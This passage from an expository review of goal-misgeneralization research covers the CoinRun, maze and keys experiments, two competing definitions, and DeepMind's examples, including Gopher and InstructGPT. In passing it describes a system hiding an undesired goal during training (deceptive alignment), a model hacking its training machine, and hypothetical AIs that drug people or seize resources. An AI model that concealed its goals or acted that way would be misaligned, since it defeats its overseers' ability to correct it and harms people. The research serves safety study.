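| Coin always at the end in training | The agent usually runs past a moved coin | The agent usually runs past a moved coin |
| A change that helped | Coins placed at random in 2% of levels | Coins spread over the last 20% of every level |

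The replication makes it unlikely that the failure came from a quirk of PPO or a lack of memory. Training on a thousand times as many levels didn't prevent the failure, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. DeepMind's original agent also earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests it got its coins by accident. This is a slightly stronger result than the academic team's.

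When the coins were spread over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Shah and colleagues called this mild diversity. The change in distance was small, but it affected many levels. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a coin in this range could be at 80, 90 or 100%. About two thirds of the training levels would have had the coin before the very end, compared with at most 2% in the academic team's smallest variation. An agent that always ran to the end would have missed many coins in training, so the algorithm had plenty of opportunity to correct it.

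### The mazes

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse looks for cheese that is normally in a random place. To implement Hubinger's idea, the team kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training and then tested the agent on the normal mazes. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. It could still find its way through the maze, as Shah had expected in 2019 for a test that moved only the target.

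However, the team had swapped the roles in Hubinger's example. He intended the agent to go to a place, the end of the maze, and worried that it would go to an object, the green arrow. The team intended the agent to go to an object, the cheese, but it went to a place instead. An agent with the same preference for places would probably have passed Hubinger's test. The experiment therefore confirmed his general prediction that an agent might competently pursue the wrong one of two goals, but not his example of which goal it would pursue.

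jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the corner won because it is simple in terms of actions: the agent just keeps moving up and to the right. adamShimi doubted this, since getting to the corner of a maze seems a good deal more complicated than running right in CoinRun. The commenter wondered whether the difference in difficulty between the proxy and the real goal decides how many examples it takes to correct the agent.

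In 2022 the team tested how strongly the agents relied on the corner by training them with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right, and increasing the region step by step from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer matched the position of the cheese exactly. This experiment also addresses Hubinger's worry better than the first maze experiment, in which the team had made the two goals identical.

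The maze and CoinRun experiments varied location differently, so comparing them doesn't show that location is a more persistent proxy in the maze. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, but those coins could be anywhere in the level. The cheese stayed in the same part of the maze, so going toward the corner remained a sensible way to start looking for it. For a fair comparison, the team would have had to scatter the cheese over the whole maze in a small share of levels, which would also have tested adamShimi's suggestion.

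In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent could follow either an object or a position. The team designed a second maze experiment that removed position as a cue and made the agent choose between color and shape. In the 2021 version of the paper, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem, which could be anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the yellow star. In the 2022 version, it learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

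The agent prefers colour to shape in both versions, and the second measures that preference. But calling the result a failure is a stretch, because the designers rewarded the agent for a yellow line and the test contained none. Langosco and colleagues described it as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. The experiment is more useful for showing that a correct reward can leave a choice open, which the agent's learning biases then decide. adamShimi asked whether the team could make the agent prefer shape by adding other yellow objects to the training mazes, which would be a good way to test how strong the bias is.

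### The keys

The team built Barnett's environment by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half the keys. The game displays the keys already collected in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally got stuck trying to collect those too for the rest of the episode.

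This outcome was milder than Barnett's prediction that the agent would collect keys and earn nothing, because it did open chests. Collecting the spare keys first mainly delayed its reward. Later rewards were discounted by 0.1% per step, so opening a chest 100 steps late would reduce its value by about 10%. The average reward was much lower in the test than in training, though part of that gap could come from a difference in how many chests it was possible to open.

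The agent's goal is also harder to name here than in CoinRun. jbkjr and Langosco described it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". This fits much of the same behavior and would be less worrying, since an agent with enough time would still open every chest. Barnett's comparison with two hand-written agents would help decide between such descriptions, because it measures how close the trained agent is to each hand-written one and doesn't rely on someone's impression of a video.

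Still, the experiment covers a case that the others don't. In the first coin and cheese experiments, the proxy and the intended goal agreed perfectly during training. But collecting keys is only a means to opening chests, and an agent that collected keys and avoided chests would have earned nothing even in training. The team called collecting keys an instrumental goal. In Hubinger's terms, it is more like the goal of the robot that sweeps as often as possible, because pursuing the proxy tends to bring about the reward without any planning. He had expected to see this kind first.

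The behaviors were consistent across several training runs with different random starting points. The team admitted in the 2021 preprint that its experiments only showed that such failures exist and didn't prove that they would occur in problems people care about, a claim it supported with theoretical arguments. The games were simple, and the team had chosen or built each one because it expected a failure, so the results provide very little evidence of how common the problem is.

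### The forum's response, and what the CoinRun agent had learned

Readers on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong welcomed the results in June 2021. Shah wrote that he was glad the experiments had "finally been run". He liked the CoinRun example best, because it showed especially clearly that the agent had kept its capabilities but not its objective. His "finally" suggests that he thought the experiments were overdue, which fits his own 2019 proposal. He gave the team credit for the demonstration but did not treat the idea as new. Neel Nanda, another commenter, praised the videos and suggested cutting them into short clips. He thought the CoinRun agent could make this problem widely known, as a funny clip of a boat in the game CoastRunners had helped to do for specification gaming.

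Jacob Hilton left the most technical comments, which were about the post's analysis of the CoinRun agent's internals. Hilton was first author on "Understanding RL Vision" (2020), which introduced tools for estimating how parts of the picture affect the critic's estimate of future reward. On ordinary levels, those tools had suggested that the agent valued the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied them to levels where the coin had been moved, it mostly no longer raised the critic's estimate. The earlier analysis had also found one feature, or pattern of activity in the network, that seemed to detect coins. On the new levels, coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws and coloured ground. The post called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

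Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His caveats were about the explanation:

- There are two slightly different versions of CoinRun. The agent had trained on the original, but the team made the moved-coin levels from the Procgen version, so the test differed from training in more than the position of the coin.
- The team had used the new levels both to pick out the important features and to measure their effect on the critic. The coin feature might still have had some effect, but too weak for the method to select it. Picking the features on ordinary levels would be a way to check.
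- If the coin did matter less on the new levels, there were two possible reasons. The lower part of the network might no longer detect it, or the upper part might detect it and give it less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture.
- The method illustrates each feature with the most extreme examples. A feature that responds only slightly to coins could therefore have coins in most of its pictures.

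These are good reasons not to read much into the pictures of features, but they do not affect the main result, which depends only on where the agent went. The post also gave more direct evidence by tracking the critic's estimate through a single game. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it came near the coin. The post concluded that both the actor and the critic had come to favour the proxy.

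But "the proxy" the agent learned could be either moving right or going to the wall, because CoinRun levels end in a tall wall. For the ICML 2022 paper, the team first looked at the critic again, calculating how much its estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall had a large effect, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The team ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, because buzzsaws, which kill the character, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. It also acknowledged that these measurements couldn't rule out some role for the coin.

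The team then tested the actor by giving the agent a wall that the character could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, while one trying to move right should keep going. The agent passed through the wall in all 114 trials, so it is unlikely that the actor would stop at such a wall more than about 3% of the time. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

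One network can learn two different goals, even though the actor and the critic share most of their lower layers, because the coin, the wall and the right end were always together in training. A critic that predicts reward from the wall gives accurate estimates there, so the advantages calculated from them are correct and train the actor to run right just as well as estimates based on the coin would. Training corrects the critic for wrong predictions and the actor for poor actions, but neither correction makes the two agree about levels that the agent has never seen.

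The finding complicates inferring an agent's goal from its network. Someone who examined only the critic would conclude that the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, and would mispredict its behavior once the wall no longer stopped it. The prediction might be right for an agent that chose its actions by using its critic to compare outcomes. But this agent's critic doesn't affect its actions after training, so saying that its goal is to move right describes the actor's behavior and doesn't hold for the network as a whole.

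## The two definitions of 2022 and DeepMind's new examples

In 2021 the academic team had left open what it means for an agent to have a goal. By 2022 both groups needed an answer, because to claim that a system competently pursues the wrong goal, they had to explain how this differs from incompetence. The academic team asked whether a goal explains the system's behavior better than a fixed rule does, while DeepMind looked at what the system already does and what someone could easily get it to do.

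### Agents and devices

The academic team built its definition on a framework from *Agents and Devices*, in which Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. David Krueger proposed using the framework after he joined the project. Orseau and Legg worked at DeepMind, so the academic team's definition also drew partly on work by DeepMind researchers.

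An observer can describe any system as a device, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent that has a goal and chooses actions that serve it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system can count as an agent even if it only reacts, which matters for the CoinRun agent, whose network had no built-in search procedure.

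Orseau and colleagues demonstrated the calculation with a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the balloons. It takes a best move toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there was only one best move at each of T steps, and the triangle always took it, the probability of the path given that goal is

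∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵀ dε = 1/(T + 1).

For 20 steps this is 1/21. Random guessing among four moves would give the same path a probability of 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. A goal therefore explains a direct path very well, but it quickly becomes a bad explanation if the triangle keeps making moves that don't serve the goal.

If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. The observer has to learn the rule by watching. If the triangle has been in a certain situation n times and went up k times, the probability that it goes up the next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). Each move starts with a probability of 1/4, which rises as the triangle repeats that move, so the device description predicts habitual behavior well.

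A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon when the shortest path took 36, and the odds were still almost 100,000 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

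Whether an observer classes something as an agent or a device can depend heavily on what kinds of agent the observer allows for. In one example, a triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course toward another. The device description fitted this path far better than an agent with a single goal did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description fitted the same path better than the device description, by an even wider margin.

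### The ICML definition

Langosco and colleagues extended the framework from balloons to reward functions in general. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happened in one run. They defined two probabilities for it, the agent mixture and the device mixture:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d, which are policies. Each η is a prior, the weight an observer gives to a reward function or device before watching anything. So p_agt(τ) is the probability of seeing this trajectory if all the observer knows is that the system is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability if all the observer knows is that it is following some fixed rule.

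A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the out-of-distribution test and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Both conditions are necessary because an agent that does what its designers intended also satisfies the inequality, and an agent that has lost its skills also gets low reward. Langosco and colleagues included this definition in the ICML proceedings version of their paper, so it was public before DeepMind's paper.

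Their formula for inferring which goal a policy is pursuing is

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

A reward function gains weight if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed behavior likely. To use the formula, someone has to specify how an agent pursuing R would behave. One common choice is to make the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with more reward are more likely. Another is to train an agent on R and see how often it produces τ, but doing this for every possible R would take far too much computation.

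The team tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of trajectory. In the first, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal square that never moves. In the second, the goal has moved, but the policy still takes the shortest path to the old square. The third imitates a policy that has memorized one route. When it starts somewhere else, it moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it meets the memorized route, it follows it. In the fourth, the policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. The possible goals included every accessible square, with equal prior weight.

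| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training situation | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability generalization failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Intended behavior | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better fit. The last column follows from Bayes' rule, if the observer initially thinks an agent and a device equally likely. The two priors of 1/2 cancel, which leaves

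P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1/(1 + e^(a − b)),

where a is −log p_agt(τ) and b is −log p_dev(τ), with natural logarithms. For the misgeneralizing policy, a − b is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9. The agent mixture makes the trajectory about eight million times as probable as the device mixture does, and the probability of an agent is about 0.9999999. The team apparently cut this off after four decimal places, since rounding would have given 1.0000.

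For the capability failure, a − b is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047. The reported 0.0674 requires a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if the team rounded the values in the table to 72 and 69.

The definition classifies all four trajectories correctly, but the margin was much smaller for the capability failure than for the others. Guessing at random among four moves for 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. So neither mixture predicted the moves much better than chance, and the device mixture did only slightly less badly. In such cases "device" just means that no goal explains the behavior. Orseau and colleagues had got a similar result for a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, with 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent.

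The test was also rather easy, because the team specified the four policies by hand. It showed that the formula can separate these patterns when the answer is known, but not that it works on trained networks. The formula might also have misclassified a different capability failure. A failed policy that walked straight into a dead end and stayed there would have looked like an agent whose goal was the dead end, because every accessible square counted as a possible goal.

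Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the definition has limited practical use, because a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. They also pointed out that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into a division between agents and devices.

### DeepMind's definition

Shah and colleagues began with any function f_θ that turns inputs into outputs, such as pictures into labels or observations into actions, and gets its parameters θ from training. Two settings of the parameters may do equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

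This describes any kind of misgeneralization, including a loss of skill. To pick out goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues defined a capability and a goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a language model's prompt or training a network further on a small amount of data. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning.

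Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal instead. Neither this definition nor the academic team's requires mesa-optimization.

They illustrated the idea with a program that books flights. The program scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night:

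score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night.

It then books the flight with the highest score. The weights (−1, −5, −3) and (1, −5, 2) both satisfy the constraints from training. With the first set, cost, stops and night flights all lower a flight's score, as most travellers would want. With the second, stops still lower the score, but a higher cost and a night departure raise it.

Such different weights can agree in training. Suppose that a customer's past choices were always between flights with different numbers of stops and costs that differed by at most one unit, and that the customer always took the flight with fewer stops. Under the first set of weights, the worst case for that flight is that it costs one unit more and leaves at night, and it still scores higher by at least 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. Under the second set, the worst case is that it costs one unit less and leaves by day, and it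 still scores higher by at least 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. Both sets therefore reproduce every choice the customer made, and more choices of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Now the customer has to choose between two direct flights, and the night flight costs one unit more than the day flight. The night flight scores 4 points less than the day flight with the first set of weights and 3 points more with the second, so a program with the second set will book the night flight. That program can still compare flights, and someone could fix it by changing two numbers, so it is capable of pursuing the intended goal. A single training choice between direct flights like these would have ruled out the wrong weights. The example needs no neural network, and no reward apart from the choices the program has to match.

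### The CoinRun agent under each definition

The CoinRun agent clearly gets less reward when the coin has moved, so it meets the first condition of the ICML definition. It is harder to show that it meets the second. The team computed the two mixtures only for the small gridworld. For CoinRun, it proposed a likely goal based on the agent's behavior and argued that a plausible proxy was enough for its purposes. Langosco and colleagues wrote in the proceedings that the behavior "demonstrates" that the agent had learned to move right, but changed the word to "suggests" in a later version.

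The CoinRun agent is probably more like AlphaGo's network than like the triangle that turned at walls, although different priors could change the answer. The triangle came out as a device because the device description best explains simple patterns of action. Running right is also a simple pattern, so one could reasonably argue that the CoinRun agent is a device too. But the agent also has to time its jumps and avoid enemies in levels it has never seen. A rule that covered all this would be long, while "get as far right as possible" would still be short.

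The formula for inferring goals clearly explains the experiment in which the agent could pass through the wall. On ordinary levels, "move right" and "reach the wall" predict nearly the same behavior, so watching the agent there hardly changes their relative weights. In the experiment, the agent went through the wall every time, which shifts almost all the weight to "move right".

DeepMind's definition requires that the agent's behavior be consistent with some goal, which is easy to name here because the agent reliably gets to the end of the level. It also requires that the agent could quickly learn to get the coin, and this needs evidence. The academic team's experiments with a few randomly placed coins don't settle it, because the team trained those agents from scratch, while the definition concerns training the finished agent a little more. That agent seems likely to learn quickly, since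 it can already run, jump and avoid enemies and would mainly have to learn where to go. But watching the original agent run past a coin isn't enough to confirm this prediction.

### Whether DeepMind's definition is more general

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described their definition as more general than Langosco and colleagues' because it applies to any kind of learning, not only reinforcement learning. This is true of the definitions as written, since Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for agents trained on a reward, while DeepMind's definition can also cover a language model or an image classifier.

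The difference is smaller for the underlying framework, though. Orseau and colleagues assumed only that a system receives a sequence of inputs and produces a sequence of outputs. The system need not have been trained by reinforcement learning, or trained at all. In principle, someone could apply the same comparison to a conversation with a language model by choosing priors over the goals and fixed rules that might explain its replies. Choosing good priors would be very difficult, but it is already difficult for a video game.

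DeepMind's definition is also stricter in requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal. In the maze experiment, for example, someone could put the cheese behind a kind of door that the agent has never seen and could not quickly learn to open. If the agent went purposefully to its usual corner, the ICML definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, while DeepMind's would count it as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues considered this condition an improvement because it picks out the cases they were worried about more precisely. The condition seems right, since it would be odd to blame an agent's goal for a failure that a better goal couldn't have prevented.

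DeepMind's definition of a goal is very loose. Almost any behavior performs some task well, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised in 2018. The ICML definition at least partly handles this by requiring an observer to say in advance which goals are plausible. Under DeepMind's definition, if every description of a task is allowed, the two kinds of failure differ only in how quickly someone could tune the model to do the intended task. A model that was merely confused, and that a little training would fix, would then count as pursuing the wrong goal.

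Shah and colleagues called their definition of capability provisional and hoped others would find a better one. They did not specify how much tuning counts as quick. Whether a model counts as capable may also depend on who tunes it, since a skilled person may find a prompt that works where others have failed.

Both definitions classify a failure that someone has already observed, so neither gives a warning beforehand. In their blog post, Shah and colleagues discussed an advanced system that hides an undesired goal during training, a danger that Hubinger and colleagues had called deceptive alignment. While the system hid this goal, its behavior would be consistent with the intended goal under DeepMind's definition, and its reward would not be low under the ICML definition.

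### The five examples

DeepMind's paper has five main examples besides its repetition of the CoinRun experiment. The team designed three to produce goal misgeneralization and found the other two in systems that people had built for other reasons.

In the monster gridworld, which the team designed, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster attacked it. It could also pick up shields. If a monster attacked an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappeared. The best policy was to focus on shields while monsters remained and on apples once the monsters were gone.

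Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in the test episodes, when few monsters were left, the agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than a second agent trained on 200-step episodes. The game and the rewards were the same for both agents, so the first agent's problem came from the situations it was trained in.

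This is close to Barnett's keys and chests example, since shields, like keys, are useful only as a means to something else. But in Barnett's example someone changes the proportions of keys and chests, while in the monster gridworld the agent reaches a situation it never saw in training just by surviving long enough.

The team tried several versions before getting this result. In early versions the agent just ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster so that it would need shields. In other versions it never learned to plan a path competently and seemed to wander about. Like the academic team's games, the experiment therefore doesn't show how common the failure is.

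The tree gridworld began as a version of the same game in which the agent would never stop learning. The team couldn't find an algorithm that learned it well, so they simplified the task until only trees were left. The agent earned a reward for chopping down trees, and new trees appeared faster when more were standing, so it should have chopped more slowly when trees became scarce.

At first the agent was too bad at chopping to do much damage, so the forest stayed full. While trees were plentiful, the rewards did not discourage chopping. As the agent improved, it cut trees down faster than they could grow back, until none were left. The trees returned slowly, and the agent eventually learned to do better.

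This experiment had no separate test, so Shah and colleagues treated whatever the agent had experienced so far as its training and whatever it did next as the test. They argued that an agent that keeps learning can still pursue the wrong goal long enough to cause harm. One reader objected that the agent had succeeded, since it made the mistake once and learned from it. That is a fair description, but the agent's success depended on the trees growing back. If the rules were changed slightly so that an extinct forest stayed extinct, the agent would never get to use what it had learned.

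The third designed example used Gopher, DeepMind's large language model. The task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the value of any unknown variable. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one unnecessary question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

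The ten examples fit two rules equally well, "ask for what you need" and "ask something, then calculate". The team had guessed that a system that has to gather information might come to treat asking as part of the task, and the idea worked immediately. Gopher could do the arithmetic, since it solved expressions with three unknowns once it had their values. Including an expression without unknowns in the prompt would probably have fixed the problem. If so, Gopher was capable of the intended goal by DeepMind's definition.

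It is less natural to say that Gopher had a goal. It may just have continued the pattern in the prompt, and describing it as a device that always begins with a question might explain its behavior at least as well as describing it as an agent. The two definitions could well give different results here. Gopher was also the only one of the five systems whose failure didn't follow training by reinforcement learning, so DeepMind's evidence that the problem is wider than reinforcement learning depends heavily on whether one accepts this case.

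Not every attempt of this kind worked. The team also thought that a language model that had learned to summarize news articles might treat stating facts about the world as part of the task, and would then make up facts when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model did invent some, but it behaved too erratically for the team to say that it was competently pursuing another goal, and they left the experiment out of the paper.

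One of the two cases the team found came from DeepMind's earlier work on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by watching others. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it doesn't know at the start. In training, an expert agent visited the spheres in the correct order, and the first agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert and kept following it while losing points, although it could observe its own reward.

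Shah and colleagues also tested the agent with its view turned upside down. It got stuck near the top edge of the map, which they gave as an example of a capability failure. The comparison with the anti-expert is useful because the same agent shows both kinds of failure, and the difference is visible in its behavior.

They wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the negative reward, and then explore to find the right order. The agent may not have been able to do this. It is good at navigating and following, but finding an order by trial and error is a different skill. If a little tuning would not have been enough to teach it that skill, this would be a capability failure too under DeepMind's own definition. The case fits the ICML definition without this problem, since the agent gets low reward and "follow the other agent" explains its path very well.

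The other case was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained, partly by reinforcement learning, on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how to rob a grocery store. The model seems to have learned to be informative even when that could do harm.

OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so they might have given the advice on robbery a high score. If they did, the model was doing what earned it reward and the fault lay in the ratings, which would make this specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. The DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's makers, who guessed that some raters would have given such answers high scores and others low ones.

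The team suggested asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to the model's advice. If so, the model had learned the wrong goal from correct ratings. If they would have preferred the advice, the ratings were wrong. When raters disagree, the answer may vary from one to the next.

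## The new name and its relation to inner alignment and mesa-optimization

In 2021, the academic team used the name "objective robustness failure", which it took from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the team thanked him for it in the ICML paper.

### How the name reached print

Langosco and colleagues also wrote in a footnote that they had adopted the term from "Shah et al. (2022)", the DeepMind paper, which had not yet come out. The reference list in the arXiv version of the ICML paper gives the DeepMind paper's seven authors and full title, followed by the word "Forthcoming".

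The academic team took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah, although the publication dates make it look as if DeepMind took it from the team's ICML paper. The DeepMind paper, by Shah and colleagues, cites the ICML paper for its experiments and definition, and describes the failure as one "that we call *goal misgeneralization*".

The ICML paper also cites "Shah, 2021", a YouTube talk called "Generalization > utility" from the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. So the team credited Shah for both the name and some of the thinking behind it. One of these sources was unpublished and the other was a video, so conference readers would have had trouble checking either. The name also fits the way Shah already talked about the problem. In a forum discussion about whether networks really search for plans, a commenter attributed the phrase "malign generalization" to him.

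Langosco and colleagues said they dropped the name "objective robustness failure" to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which designers write down the wrong reward. The old name was probably confusing because machine learning researchers often use "objective" for whatever training maximizes. They could easily think the name referred to a faulty reward, though the reward in CoinRun was correct.

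In a footnote, they gave two more reasons for not calling the failure misaligned mesa-optimization. They wanted to emphasize its connection to out-of-distribution generalization, and they didn't want their term to depend on a notion of optimization. They conceded that goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimization might be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

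Another footnote seems to contradict this, because it explains "goal" as "goal-directed (optimizing) behavior". It is hard to discuss goals without mentioning optimization, but the footnotes are compatible if "optimizing" only describes how the behavior looks from outside and the team was avoiding any assumption about a search inside the network.

Langosco and colleagues didn't remove the old vocabulary completely. Their proceedings abstract still called goal misgeneralization a "robustness failure", which they changed to "generalization failure" in the arXiv version. The appendix still labels two of the gridworld trajectories "OR Failure" and "CR Failure", short for objective robustness and capability robustness.

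### The terminology discussion of June 2021

The academic team was already unhappy with its terminology in 2021. On 23 June, it posted its experiments on the forums along with "Discussion: Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology", which distinguished two ways of dividing up the alignment problem.

| | Objective-focused approach | Generalization-focused approach |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What objective does the model pursue? | How will the model behave out-of-distribution? |
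| Meaning of outer alignment | A model that did perfectly on the training objective, with unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want | Training produces the behavior people want in the training situations |
| What remains to be solved | Getting the model to pursue that objective, even in new situations | Making sure the model never behaves catastrophically on any input |
| Who held it | Hubinger and his co-authors in 2019, and Hubinger in 2020 | Shah, in his talk and in forum comments |

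The two approaches largely agree about the original CoinRun experiment, where the reward was correct. They disagree about a variant in which the designers still want the agent to get the coin but reward it for reaching the right end of the level. On the objective-focused approach, this is an outer alignment failure, because an agent that perfectly optimized the reward would run past any coin that wasn't at the end. On the generalization-focused approach, outer alignment is fine, because the agent gets the coin on every training level, and the failure is in generalization.

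On the training levels, though, the two rewards give the same numbers, so training would produce the same agent with either. The main argument for Shah's approach is that the rewards a function would assign outside training don't affect the model that training produces, and designers can only check how a model behaves in situations they have tried.

The post also criticized the idea of a behavioral objective, on which the objective-focused approach depends. If someone infers the objective from everything the agent would ever do, they already know what it does in every situation and whether it is safe, so they learn nothing more from the objective. A limited number of observations fits many objectives, which may imply different behavior in a new situation. The post added that a powerful system might follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that no simple objective describes. But it said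 the objective-focused approach would be useful if models planned with goals that researchers could find inside them.

Shah's approach doesn't sharply separate the two kinds of failure either. The post described a spectrum, from models that become inept in new situations to models that stay competent and do something nobody wants. One commenter thought that every robustness failure could be described as a failure of the objective, and asked for an example of a capability failure that couldn't be described that way. Another asked about a model that hacks the computer it is training on. Under the generalization-focused approach, this would seem to be an outer alignment failure even if the reward was exactly right, because the bad behavior happens in training. This odd result suggests that the newer meaning of "outer alignment" has problems of its own.

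Shah commented that he strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach. He added that his preference wasn't independent evidence, because the post's description of that approach came from his presentations and comments and from conversations with the team.

The team kept "objective robustness" for the time being. It avoided "inner misalignment" because many readers would associate the term with mesa-optimization and might mistake the experiments for its first demonstration, which the post said they were not. A commenter called abergal preferred "inner alignment" for the whole category and "mesa optimization failures" for the narrower one. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a follow-up post, proposed a scheme that left objective robustness out of the objective-focused approach. Its author somewhat regretted this and thought the idea fitted better with the generalization-focused approach,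 where the new name also ended up.

### Mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization apart

The 2022 papers differ on how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues called mesa-optimization "a type of goal misgeneralization" in which the model runs a search with an explicit objective. They also treated "inner misalignment" and "goal misgeneralization" as names for the same mismatch between the objective designers use to build a system and the one that best describes its behavior. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are "two distinct behaviors" and that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

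The ICML paper is right that goal misgeneralization is distinct from mesa-optimization, and its gridworld provides a case of goal misgeneralization without mesa-optimization. One policy there always takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. Someone could write this policy as a table with one move for each square, or at most 400 entries in a 20-by-20 grid. A program that looks up its moves in a table doesn't compare plans and has no objective written inside it, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. But it would follow the same path and get the same low reward, and the ICML definition depends only on the path and the reward, so it would still count as an agent with the wrong goal.

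The reverse case would be a maze agent that has learned to plan routes and always plans one to the cheese, wherever the cheese is. This agent is a mesa-optimizer, because training has produced a search with an objective. But its objective is the intended one, so nothing has misgeneralized. DeepMind's sentence is therefore wrong if taken literally. Shah and colleagues presumably meant mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective, and the sentence is much more reasonable for those.

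Langosco and colleagues described a less harmless case, in which a mesa-optimizer has the correct objective but pursues it by undesirable means. Their example was a prediction system that makes self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose it forecasts bank failures and discovers that when it predicts one, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. The system is then pursuing accuracy, as its designers trained it to. If accuracy was the wrong objective because the designers also wanted the banks to survive, then the reward was misspecified, which is still not goal misgeneralization.

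DeepMind's flight-booking program is harder to classify. It picks the flight with the highest score from a list, so it does search by an explicit objective, and it has learned the wrong weights for it. However, its programmers wrote the search, and training only supplied the weights. The program doesn't qualify as mesa-optimization if the model has to learn to search, as the ICML paper describes it, but it arguably does if training only has to select a program that searches.

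The academic team could apply its new term to the CoinRun network without settling whether the network runs a search.

### The objection to "misgeneralization"

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the new name in a LessWrong post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He imagined two AIs that both make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers. The first cares about happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it puts each person in a separate cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second never cared about happiness, but has a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to balance out in helpful behavior during training. When it becomes more powerful, the balance shifts, and it uses most of the universe for other things.

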